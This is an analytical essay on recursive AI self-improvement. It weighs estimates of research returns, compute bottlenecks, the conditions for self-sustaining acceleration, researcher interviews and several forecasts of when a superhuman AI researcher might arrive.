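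### How uncertain *r* is

If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have tripled every year, which gives an *r* of 1, on the boundary.

They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and these give very different answers. The last column below assumes that research effort triples every year.

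| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an older estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of model development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of model development, a newer estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, the same gain in efficiency implies a lower *r*.

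In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used an equally wide range of values, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier found values both above and below 1 for other kinds of software, such as chess programs.

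So we can't determine from the existing data whether *r* is above 1. Almost all of the data also comes from a period when people did the research, and AI researchers might run into diminishing returns earlier or later than people did.

### When experiments run out of chips

The table of doubling times assumes that more AI researchers bring a proportional increase in research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

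The effect of this depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table compares two possibilities, both with fixed compute. The middle column uses Cotra's rule, in which research effort rises with the square root of labour. The last column assumes that labour and compute are much poorer substitutes for each other, with effort equal to 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *L* is labour and *E* is compute for experiments, both starting at 1.

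| AI labour | Effort if compute is partly replaceable | Effort if compute is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, AI researchers could at most double research effort, however many there were. Even the milder rule makes an explosion considerably harder, because doubling efficiency raises effort only about 1.4 times. Progress would then speed up only if *r* were above 2.

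Better researchers may choose more informative experiments, and more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading laboratories to try to measure how readily research labour can replace compute. They found that it could do so readily in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models.

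Davidson (2026) thinks, in *Updates from METR report*, that METR's findings rule out only the most extreme bottleneck. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour must have some effect. But progress could still be limited to several times today's pace, and a laboratory would not notice that limit until it got closer.

A laboratory could test whether its gains feed on themselves by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers might guess badly, but even rough answers would help because there is so little evidence now.

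A different bottleneck arises if new algorithms work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 doesn't increase capability unless training compute also grows. The evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales fits this idea. But it might also mean that companies with growing supplies of chips had little reason to look for algorithms that work without more chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply might find such algorithms.

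### Conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, wanted to know whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do part of the research. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI can keep going without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

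*r* × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggests that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how much uplift each point adds, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Opus 4.8 they used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That works out at about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. They concluded that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough.

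This conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is more than enough. If the true uplift was only twofold, each point was worth just over 4%, which is too little in either case. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first. This is the main reason Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

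Even if the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50, so the whole can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt". It seems most likely where results are easy to check, as with AlphaEvolve's kernels.

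AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. In that case the loop would speed up AI research but have less effect on the economy, at least until some of the new algorithms improved its other skills.

Gains can also feed back through money. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. This is clearly happening at individual companies. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop could not, but it would be slower, and it depends on people building data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such an acceleration would only weakly support the seed AI hypothesis, because it would need ever more hardware from outside.

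*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also suggests that the loop may die out because good evaluation can't keep up, or that the resources needed for each round may grow explosively. It proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from the first few rounds where a system's progress will level off. The experiments with self-editing agents and self-training models would be a natural place to start, since those loops are small enough to run until they stop.

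### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Seventeen people described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally does whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. This could be because company staff saw stronger evidence, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join an AI company.

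The interviews are better evidence of how these researchers think than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found many participants through papers on self-improvement, related workshops and personal recommendations. They also gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that mixes two cases by describing each new AI as arriving "faster and better than the last time" and the result as exponential growth. In the growth model, growth is exponential when *r* is exactly 1, and progress then does not speed up.

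Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research models for internal use. The usual reasons were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce compute for the company's own research. One participant thought that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others thought that companies would have to release their models to raise money. If companies do keep their best models internal, improvements will spread more slowly between firms, which would weaken Hanson's argument. Outsiders would also find it harder to estimate *r*.

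### Cotra's extrapolation

Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, most forecasters expected a slower start. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (training compute combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

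In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' productivity had increased about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. He thought an unusually large training run, or chance, better explained Mythos Preview's high scores.

Cotra, who largely accepted METR's doubling, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If AI already lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI should soon let them work even faster and so build still better AI.

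This relies on the acceleration compounding, but by Cotra's own reasoning uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level. Raising the pace further would require uplift to grow faster still, which amounts to the loop passing Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The single step up in Anthropic's benchmark record doesn't yet suggest that this is happening, though the redacted evidence may.

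### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made the most detailed forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

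They read METR's findings as an acceleration of about 1.7 times due to AI alone, and combined several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
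| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates do not depend on *r* being above 1. They assume that recent trends will continue until AI can do the whole job, which might not happen if the last few tasks, such as choosing research directions, are much harder than the rest. The broader forecast, about AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, depends more on the feedback loop.

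The methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same company's data and its staff's own estimates.

The earliest date is the least convincing. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched this acceleration and took its dates from those. When something happens that was so unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

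Forecasts in this field have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The same month, a simpler model by Kwa, listed among METR's research notes, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Such models are very sensitive to their inputs. Davidson's earlier model, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of the economy's cognitive work to all of it within a year. That chance rose to about 40% when the model assumed that human-level AI would need 100,000 times less training compute.

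Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can move the date a lot.

Davidson, whose simple model the group used, is also less confident than they are that progress will keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three steps. METR's findings convinced him that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. They changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour raises total research effort, because compute may still become a bottleneck, and made him somewhat more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of effort brings. He now thinks full automation is closer than he had believed, but that the loop "could still go either way" after that.

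A feedback loop that fades could still bring very fast progress for a while. Suppose full automation made software research ten times as fast at first, so that efficiency doubled in under a month instead of nine months, and *r* was only 0.7. Each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, and after eight doublings the pace would be back to roughly today's. The eight doublings, a 256-fold gain in efficiency, would have taken about two years instead of six.
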